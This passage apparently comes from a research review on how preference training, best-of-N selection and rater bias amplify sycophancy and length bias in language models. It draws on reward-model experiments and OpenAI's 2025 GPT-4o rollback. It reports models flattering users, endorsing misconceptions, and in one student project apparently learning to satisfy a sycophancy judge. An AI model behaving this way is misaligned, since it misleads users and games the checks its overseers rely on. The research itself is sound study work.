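Here p is the share of agreeing answers under the base policy. For β = 1 this gives 4.2 points, close to the exact figure. Under weak optimisation, agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average and shrinks if they score lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, likewise interprets the result as showing that RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on bias in the comparisons.

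### A base policy that is already certain

The factor p × (1 − p) is zero when the base policy always corrects the user or always agrees, because optimisation then has only one kind of response to select from. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, effectively avoids amplification. Near-certainty gives less protection when optimisation is strong. At β = 10, the same score gap would raise a 1% rate of agreement with the user to 7%.

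A model can also be confident in an answer and still change it when a user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through instruction tuning and preference training to the released assistants. They measured each model's confidence in a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, then objected to the answer. Base models largely kept their answers when the objection gave no reason or alternative, while every later version changed its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another option, most of the later versions abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. The p that matters for amplification is the chance that the model agrees after the user has spoken, so the model's confidence on a neutral version of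 the question predicts it poorly.

Yao and colleagues also found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models are therefore somewhat sycophantic before preference training, which can then enlarge the tendency. Preference training also can't be the only reason models give way in conversation, because versions with instruction tuning but no preference training gave way too.

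### Rare answers with very high scores

Averages become unreliable as β grows, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few correcting answers score highest.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 95% score 0 and 5%, perhaps the unusually clear and tactful ones, score 3, so the average is only 0.15. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1, as the averages predict. At β = 2 it falls to 13%, because most answers are now corrections that score 3. Similarly, agreement can rise even when agreeing answers have the lower average, if a few of them score extremely well. An auditor who compared only mean rewards would get the direction wrong in that case and at β = 2.

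### Why best-of-N ignores the size of the gap

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If an answer outscores a fraction U of what the base policy would write, it comes first among N draws when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Sampling therefore multiplies the answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), and a trait becomes more common if it covaries positively with that factor. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking almost disappears. This formula is exact as long as no two answers tie, whereas the formula for RLHF describes an ideal that training only approaches.

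If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

It returns an agreeing answer the other 76% of the time, the same share as RLHF gives at β = 10. Its share would be the same whether the gap between the two kinds of answer were 0.20 or 0.0002. Best-of-16 would raise agreement to 99.7%.

Scores usually overlap much more than that. Suppose the scores for both kinds of answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and agreeing answers still score 0.20 higher on average. Best-of-4 then gives about 34% agreement and best-of-16 about 38%. Which answer is selected now depends mostly on how good it is in other respects, and agreement adds only a slight advantage.

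The RLHF formula still gives 76% at β = 10 for these overlapping scores, because the spread is the same on both sides and cancels. But if one answer scores a point higher than another, β = 10 would also multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000 in favour of the higher-scoring answer. The ideal distribution would consist of answers that the base policy almost never produces, and a real training run might never sample them.

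### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to score one kind above the other. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs and use them to define rater bias. For each mixed pair, take P, the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, and convert it to log-odds:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

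A positive B means a tilt towards agreeing with whatever the user believes. B can therefore be positive for people on both sides of the same dispute, and a dataset that represents both sides fairly will not remove the tilt.

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a flexible enough reward model with unlimited data will reproduce every P exactly. The score gap in each pair must then equal that pair's log-odds, so the average gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals B, which is the paper's fourth theorem. Combined with the rule for weak optimisation, this theorem implies that training will increase agreement on any prompt where B is positive, at least at first.

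B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided results, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers are measured in tone and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09.

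In this example, very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement, mainly by removing the fawning answers. The measured answers that agree with the user score higher than the corrections, so by β = 1 agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. A negative B therefore does not rule out sycophancy, and the kind that remains may be harder for a user to notice.

Real choices needn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For that case Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result: agreeing answers still score higher on average if

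B > ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 meets the condition only when the model's predictions are within 1.8 percentage points of the truth on average. Reward models can easily miss that. A gap may still exist when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer promises one. The paper includes an invented set of four answers whose choice probabilities don't fit the formula. There B is +0.32, yet the fitted reward model scores correcting answers 0.07 higher.

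Shapira and colleagues conjecture that B would be smaller, and assistants less sycophantic, if the people who judged the answers hadn't also written the prompts, but they didn't test this.

### A penalty for agreeing

The paper's remedy is to subtract an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The right amount for a prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

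or zero if that is negative, where an answer's weight is exp(β × reward). In the opening example λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap and holds agreement at 30% for every β. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one stays closest to what training would otherwise have produced. The penalty stops sycophancy from growing, and does nothing about the 30% that was there before.

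Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so the proposal is to use one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. That value would overcorrect on some prompts and undercorrect on others. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement expressed only through framing. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

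Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Shapira and colleagues cite this work but didn't test their own version on a model. A Stanford student project, *CS 224R Final Report*, subtracted an AI judge's sycophancy score during training. That score fell, but a measure taken from inside the model rose. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect if the assistant had learned to satisfy the judge.

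A weaker general remedy is to lower β. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the penalty for moving away from the base policy as the main practical tool against over-optimisation. However, lowering β holds back every trait that the reward favours, including the useful ones.

### Reward gaps in public models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a test set published by Sharma's team. The questions came mainly from the quiz collections TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests an answer. For example, on whether muscle can turn into fat, the user says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

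For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 replies. It was told to support the user's stance in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the replies: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion).

The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, and it was similar for all three reward models.

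The researchers then used best-of-N sampling on a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B with instruction tuning but no RLHF. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The theory predicts this, but the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so a very different result would have been surprising. The test shows that score gaps measured on replies written to instructions carry over to replies a model writes without those instructions.

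A third comparison found more sycophancy in an RLHF-trained version of the same Llama model. The team used an existing version instead of training one against the reward models they had measured, so its sycophancy could have come from another reward or from the training data.

Several features of the design make the 30–40% figure uncertain. The two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the replies as well as their position, and the authors acknowledge that they didn't control for this. Some prompts contain no false belief, such as one where the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. In one of the templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so it isn't an error for a reward model to prefer agreement there.

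Shapira's three reward models are also small by current standards. Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models that could identify a correct answer switched to a wrong one suggested by the user. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a DeBERTa model switched on 55% of questions and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on 22%. On multiple-choice arithmetic problems, their rates were 87% and 25%. Reward models evidently differ more than Shapira's three suggest.

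A gap in favour of agreement on a third of prompts needn't raise sycophancy overall, because optimisation also reduces it on the remaining prompts. Suppose the gap is 0.20 in favour of agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.20 in favour of correction on the rest, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on both groups. Average agreement first falls, to 28% at β = 5, then returns to 30% at β = 10 and approaches 35% only under much stronger optimisation. The average hides that the assistant has become very sycophantic on some questions and very firm on others.

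### Whether the margins in real labels are large enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to measuring B in real labels. They counted the pairs in which exactly one answer agreed with the user inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, that answer was the preferred one in 10.9% of all pairs and the rejected one in 8.8%, so it was preferred in 55% of the pairs they counted. The table applies the earlier formula to each dataset's result, again starting from a base policy that agrees 30% of the time.

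| Dataset | Inappropriately agreeing answer wins | Score gap | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 30% | 32% | 33% |

The margins in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF are therefore large enough, in principle, for training to amplify the bias substantially, but those in Community Alignment are not. The starting share is also plausible. Bhattacharjee's team had three AI graders judge the same answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and each grader classed between 31% and 42% of them as inappropriate agreement.

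These win rates are only a rough substitute for B. They pool all prompts, whereas B requires the probability for each pair, and most pairs in these datasets have a single vote. The win rates also aren't adjusted for other traits, such as friendliness, which a reward model might learn to reward separately from agreement.

Other features of the labels could make the gap larger than the table suggests. The theory assumes a reward model that learns the right scores for every prompt separately, so it ignores any tendency to learn a preference for agreement from cases where the user is right and apply it where the user is mistaken. This effect could be large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted pairs in which exactly one answer wrongly challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, the other answer won 74% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.05.

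The theory treats agreement as all or nothing when it connects rater bias to reward, so it doesn't cover an answer that accepts the user's main point but disputes a detail. It also assumes the reward model stays fixed, although developers may collect new labels and retrain it as the assistant changes.

The largest unknown is how much optimisation pressure a developer applies. The effect depends on β multiplied by the gap, and neither number is public for leading assistants. An experiment by Bhattacharjee's team gives some idea of how quickly the effect grows, though its rewards came from an AI judge instead of human labels. The team picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and trained Llama 3.2 3B under pairs of grading instructions, one favouring a value and the other its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement between the two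 versions was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The difference was still growing when training stopped, but it was smaller than the rise in the worked example at β = 1.

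## Retraining experiments that trace a bias to the labels

To show that labels caused an assistant's behaviour, a researcher would have to train the assistant twice, using the same base model, prompts, candidate answers and settings but different labels. If the second assistant flattered users less, and repeated runs gave the same result, the labels must account for the difference. An audit of existing labels can't show this, because the assistant might have learned to flatter from its original training text or from example conversations.

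The best comparison is with labels that favour neither kind of answer. Suppose raters chose the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.20 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Deleting ten of those 55 comparisons leaves 45 wins on each side and removes the gap. Reversing those ten labels instead leaves 45 wins for agreement and 55 for correction, a gap of 0.20 in the other direction. Reversal therefore changes the reward by twice the original bias, so researchers who use it can overstate how much of a behaviour the original labels caused.

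Few people can run the full experiment, because training an assistant costs much more than training a reward model and developers rarely publish their labels. Many researchers therefore change the labels and retrain only the reward model, or take a finished reward model and observe which answers it scores higher.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues had access to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Its helpfulness labels came from people and included the HH-RLHF comparisons that the team had audited, while an AI model had supplied the harmlessness labels. They tracked three behaviours as they optimised answers against it:

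- Feedback sycophancy: judging an argument more favourably when the user likes it.
- Answer sycophancy: changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry sycophancy: repeating a user's mistake, for example by analysing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath when the assistant knows who wrote it.

Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In another test, best-of-N sampling from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, with N up to 32, reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. The same reward model therefore made mimicry more common in one test and less common in the other. The reason could be the starting model, the prompts or the optimisation method, which all differed between the tests. Both outcomes are consistent with the mathematics of amplification, because the effect of a reward depends on the answers the starting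 model tends to write.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed this sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it, but the sycophancy remained.

They also built a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Given the same candidate answers, the ordinary version consistently picked more sycophantic ones. Only the reward differed, so it caused the difference in the answers picked. But the team changed the reward with an instruction and didn't change the labels, so the comparison doesn't show where the ordinary version's preference for sycophantic answers came from.

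Another test used the 266 misconceptions from the crowdworker experiment. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction with no details 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the persuasive answer, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Both kinds of correction are equally truthful and disagree with the user equally, so a preference for agreement alone can't explain the 95%. People wrote the bare corrections, while a model wrote the explained ones. The false answers were the same carefully selected ones that the crowdworkers had seen.

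The team then tested how well the reward model could pick truthful answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The model wrote 4,096 answers about each misconception, a few of which were truthful anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's reward model picked one about 75% of the time. On roughly half of these misconceptions, then, it picked a false answer when a truthful one was available. This happened if even one of the thousands of false answers scored higher than every truthful one.

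### Training for length

Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on instruction-tuned Llama 7B models, with a separate reward model for each of three datasets (WebGPT, Stack Exchange and the synthetic RLCD). Answers became longer and rewards rose in every case. To find out how much of the rise came from length, the team grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range, where longer answers can't explain an improvement.

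| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is weakly supported because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The share was 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy, where the lengths overlapped more. The Stack Exchange answers began close to the maximum length, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

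The team next replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, which was highest for answers that reached a target length. AI judges compared the resulting assistants with the originals.

| Training or selection method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |
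| Length as the reward, no penalty for drifting | 53% | 58% | 51% |

The percentages show how often the judges preferred each method's answers to those of the original model. A reward that measured only length did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The AI judges may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers from the original model was longer than the answers from the model trained for length and still did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the assistant had to lengthen its answers with description.

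### Removing the length imbalance

Those runs show what a reward model rewards. To test whether the comparisons were the cause, the team trained new reward models on the length-balanced data described earlier, then used them to train new assistants.

On Stack Exchange, the new assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under ordinary RLHF and 203 before training. The AI judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. The base model and the procedure were the same, so the change in the comparisons caused these differences. The balanced dataset was also smaller, but that alone probably wouldn't make answers shorter than before training. This is good evidence that the length imbalance in the upvotes had lengthened the assistant's answers.

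Balancing worked less well on RLCD and WebGPT. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The new assistant's answers were a little shorter (82 tokens instead of 94) but lost to the ordinary assistant's answers. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, and the paper reports no results for an assistant trained with it.

Reward models can learn to prefer longer answers even when the dataset as a whole is balanced. When the team tracked individual comparisons through training, the models' confidence stayed low on most of them. The comparisons on which confidence became high tended to be ones the longer answer had won, and most of the high-confidence errors came from favouring the longer answer when the shorter one had won. A small set of easy examples may therefore teach the length preference.

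The researchers also reduced the length bias by adding pairs to the reward model's training data in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt, so that relevance decided the winner. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly improved accuracy. The assistant trained with this reward model wrote 139 tokens on average instead of 230, and the judges liked its answers about as much. All the original comparisons were still in the training data, so how much of a bias an assistant picks up also depends on the rest of the data.

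### Reversing labels and adding counterexamples

Movva and colleagues had found a penalty for refusing requests in Chatbot Arena. They reversed up to 1,000 labels on the pairs where this trait was strongest and retrained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

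A score of 8.9% is far below chance, so the original reward model must have systematically favoured unsafe answers. Its score had no built-in direction before training, so the Arena votes are the obvious source of the bias. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because reversing 1,000 labels both removes votes for unsafe answers and adds votes against them. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing the labels also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points on the Arena leaderboard, moving it above Gemini 1.5 Pro.

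Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added new comparisons instead of altering old ones. They studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions were rewrites. To exaggerate jargon, for example, the model turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

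The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five traits, their rankings conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness they did so in more than half. The average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was −0.12 for people, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for the reward models.

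In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, which the team treats as human-labelled, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' preferences lean the same way but are stronger, which is consistent with training having enlarged the imbalances. This isn't proof, because answers in the training data differ in many ways, while the rewritten pairs isolate one trait.

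The counterexamples came from training comparisons in which neither answer had the trait. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include the trait, and the new version was added to the data as the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in general accuracy. Most of the reduction came from vagueness, where conflict fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Conflict over length fell by only 3.4 points. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

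Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the extra training to penalise such answers moved them further from the human choices. This is a failure only if the aim is to predict what people choose. If people choose flattery too often, the shift is an improvement, even though the measure of conflict counts it as an error.

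### Biases in current reward models

Developers have tried to remove known biases from newer reward models, with mixed success. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 or 477 words. An older DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer more often when it was short and sometimes chose the incorrect answer over the long correct one.

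The reward models also remain biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge.

In the team's sycophancy test, a user suggests an answer to a question that the reward model can answer unaided. The test included both right and wrong suggestions.

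| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models had the same reward training but started from different language models. They agreed with mistaken users between 24% and 43% of the time, so the labels alone can't determine how sycophantic a reward model becomes. DeBERTa had answered all of these questions correctly on its own, but it rejected the right answer 40% of the time when the user suggested that answer. This looks more like confusion than a tendency to agree with the user.

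Fein and colleagues then tried to remove biases from inside the reward models, without changing any labels. To find a direction for length, they took the difference between the model's average internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for long answers and for short ones. They removed the part of each new activation that lay along that direction before the model computed its score.

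The correction worked fairly well for length. When the corrected reward models chose among 64 answers to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests, and accuracy on math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a sycophancy direction reduced agreement with users who were wrong only when it also reduced agreement with users who were right or made something else worse. This is the expected result if the reward models had learned a general bonus for agreement from cases where the user was right. A reward model might still distinguish the two cases in a more complicated way that a single direction can't capture.

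### Estimating the effect of one label

Retraining the model once per label would be far too slow to check thousands of labels. An influence function instead estimates how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

Take a reward model with a single weight, which multiplies the difference in length between two answers. It learns from 100 comparisons, each with one answer a unit longer than the other, and raters chose the longer answer in 60 of them. The fitted weight is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Removing one of those 60 labels and refitting gives ln(59/40) = 0.389, a fall of 0.017. The influence function gets the same figure without refitting. It divides the label's push on the weight (0.4, one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice) by the resistance from all the labels together (100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24):

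0.4 / 24 = 0.017

In a large model, the push is a gradient, a list of how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) responds to each parameter. The resistance is a matrix H, the Hessian, which records how sharply the loss curves. To find out whether a label does harm, the auditor supplies a validation set, a small collection of comparisons with trusted labels, and calculates

influence = −(gradient of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

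A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made this practical for an 8-billion-parameter reward model by approximating H⁻¹ and compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They planted a bias in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF by reversing some labels. To favour length, they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that longer answers won. To favour sycophancy, they reversed 4.17% so that answers a language model had rated as more sycophantic won. They then checked whether the reversed labels had unusually high influence scores.

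The validation set made to detect length bias had 2,629 comparisons in which a helpful, concise answer had won, and the one made to detect sycophancy had 171 in which a helpful, objective answer had won. Influence scores computed with these sets separated reversed labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. As few as 50 validation comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. A validation set from HelpSteer2 gave an AUC of only 0.62.

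An AUC of 0.711 is less useful than it sounds when few labels are reversed. If the influence scores of reversed and unreversed labels follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the labels reversed for sycophancy would flag about 3,400 labels, only about 310 of them reversed. For length, catching half would mean flagging about 2,100 labels, including 490 reversed ones. Someone would still have to read the flagged comparisons, although some of the apparent false alarms would be mistakes by the original raters.

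### Planted and natural biases

Researchers plant biases because they can't score a detection method without knowing which examples are at fault. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a study of tracing bad behaviour to training examples, notes that real datasets don't record this, so it adds known bad examples.

Planting the biased labels makes the task easier in several ways. The researchers know which trait to look for and can build a validation set around it. All the planted labels push in the same direction, and each reverses a choice a rater had made, so it often favours the worse answer. When raters naturally prefer longer answers, there may be no individual label that looks wrong. In the one-weight example, raters chose the longer answer 60 times, ten more than expected by chance, but the data doesn't show which ten were extra. All 60 labels have the same influence, whether the rater liked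 length or the longer answer was better. A larger reward model can draw finer distinctions, but only if it has learned to recognise quality separately from length.

Min and colleagues also tried their method on the original HH-RLHF labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that did the most harm on the concise validation set and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100, so the method does find doubtful labels in real data. The reviewers judged whether each label was right, not why the rater had chosen it, so the mistakes could have causes other than a preference for longer responses. They also judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so deleting everything the method flags would remove sound labels too.

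The results also depend on what the auditor measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted two kinds of corrupted example, wrong answers and mismatched explanations, and found that the scores identified one kind or the other depending on the measure used. An auditor working with natural data doesn't know in advance which kind it contains.

A single comparison can also have effects that are hard to predict from its label. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined a training pair in which the model refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. The paper estimated that this pair made the model more likely to refuse violent requests, as one would expect. It also estimated that the pair made the model more likely to refuse requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and less likely to refuse requests about copyright permission. The paper treats such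 findings as hypotheses to test by retraining.

### From the reward model to the assistant

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted from the preference data to the trained assistant. It examined OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had released its preference data and versions from different stages of training. After direct preference optimisation, the model tended to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distraction. The researchers used the model's internal activations to find the comparisons responsible, then changed the data and retrained the model. Deleting those comparisons reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, switching their labels reduced it by 78%, and removing answers from the models that wrote the problematic ones reduced it by 85%.

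Deletion alone removed well over half of the behaviour, which is strong evidence that the preference data caused most of it. Removing whole source models had a larger effect, suggesting that the choice of candidate answers mattered as well as the labels. But GPT-4o graded those answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about human raters.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where the labels came from | How far they followed the effect |
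|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Strength of optimisation, and an instruction to the reward model | People and AI | Assistant |
| Singhal and colleagues | Balance of long and short winners | Human raters, upvotes and synthetic data | Assistant |
| Movva and colleagues | Up to 1,000 reversed labels | Arena visitors | Reward model |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Added counterexamples | A mixed collection | Reward model |
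| Min and colleagues | Planted biases | Crowdworkers, with some labels reversed | Reward model |
| Fein and colleagues | Directions inside the reward model | Several collections | Reward model, and best-of-N for length |
| *Probe-Based Data Attribution* | Deleted or switched comparisons | GPT-4o | Assistant |

A change in a reward model may not produce a proportional change in the assistant. Fein and colleagues note that the base policy, training algorithm and sampling method may all affect how far a bias spreads, but they didn't test this. Singhal's RLCD assistant still wrote longer answers than the original model after the team balanced the data.

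The Stack Exchange experiment connects people's votes to an assistant's behaviour for length. None of these studies tests sycophancy by removing a preference for agreement from human labels and then retraining an assistant. Sharma and colleagues come closest. They tracked how sycophancy changed as they optimised against a reward model trained partly on human labels, but they did not change those labels.

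## Deployed assistants and other sources of the same biases

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a reward based on users' ratings. Human feedback may therefore have made the model sycophantic, but it is only one of several possible sources of the behaviour.

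### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI first gave a brief explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, each combining many small changes that it had tested separately. In the two main stages of training an update, OpenAI first teaches the model to imitate ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. It chooses those rewards by considering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

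The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings differ from the labels in a preference dataset because the user sees only one answer. They also come only from people who choose to give them, and who are judging replies to their own messages. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people in that position gave higher ratings to advice that took their side.

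OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". A made-up example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

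0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22

and training discourages flattery. If the primary reward has only 60% of the weight, the advantage becomes

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

and training encourages it. Both rewards still score the answers exactly as before. An audit of either one alone would miss the change, because the balance between them caused it.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. None of them checked for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial in which some users get the new version) seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

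The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and also do better in the test.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

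### What outsiders could check

Users could see the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI could test the company's explanation. That would require training the same update with and without the thumbs reward, or at least examining the ratings and the weight they received. OpenAI published neither, and it doesn't report having run the comparison. It said only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift.

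It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who understood the April update to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs ratings and considered any use of them risky. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described such ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. The April update may have introduced the ratings as a direct reward after earlier updates used them in another way.

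A *New York Times* investigation provides some independent evidence. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version labelled "HH" inside the company won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Choosing a version by how often users return also lets their tastes shape an assistant, even if no rater compares two answers.

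The April thumbs reward may have strengthened a tendency that already existed. According to the same investigation, published in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the first signs of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a stream of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The Decoder adds that the March version, which OpenAI returned to after the rollback, also had problems with sycophancy.

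### Habits that developers traced to a reward

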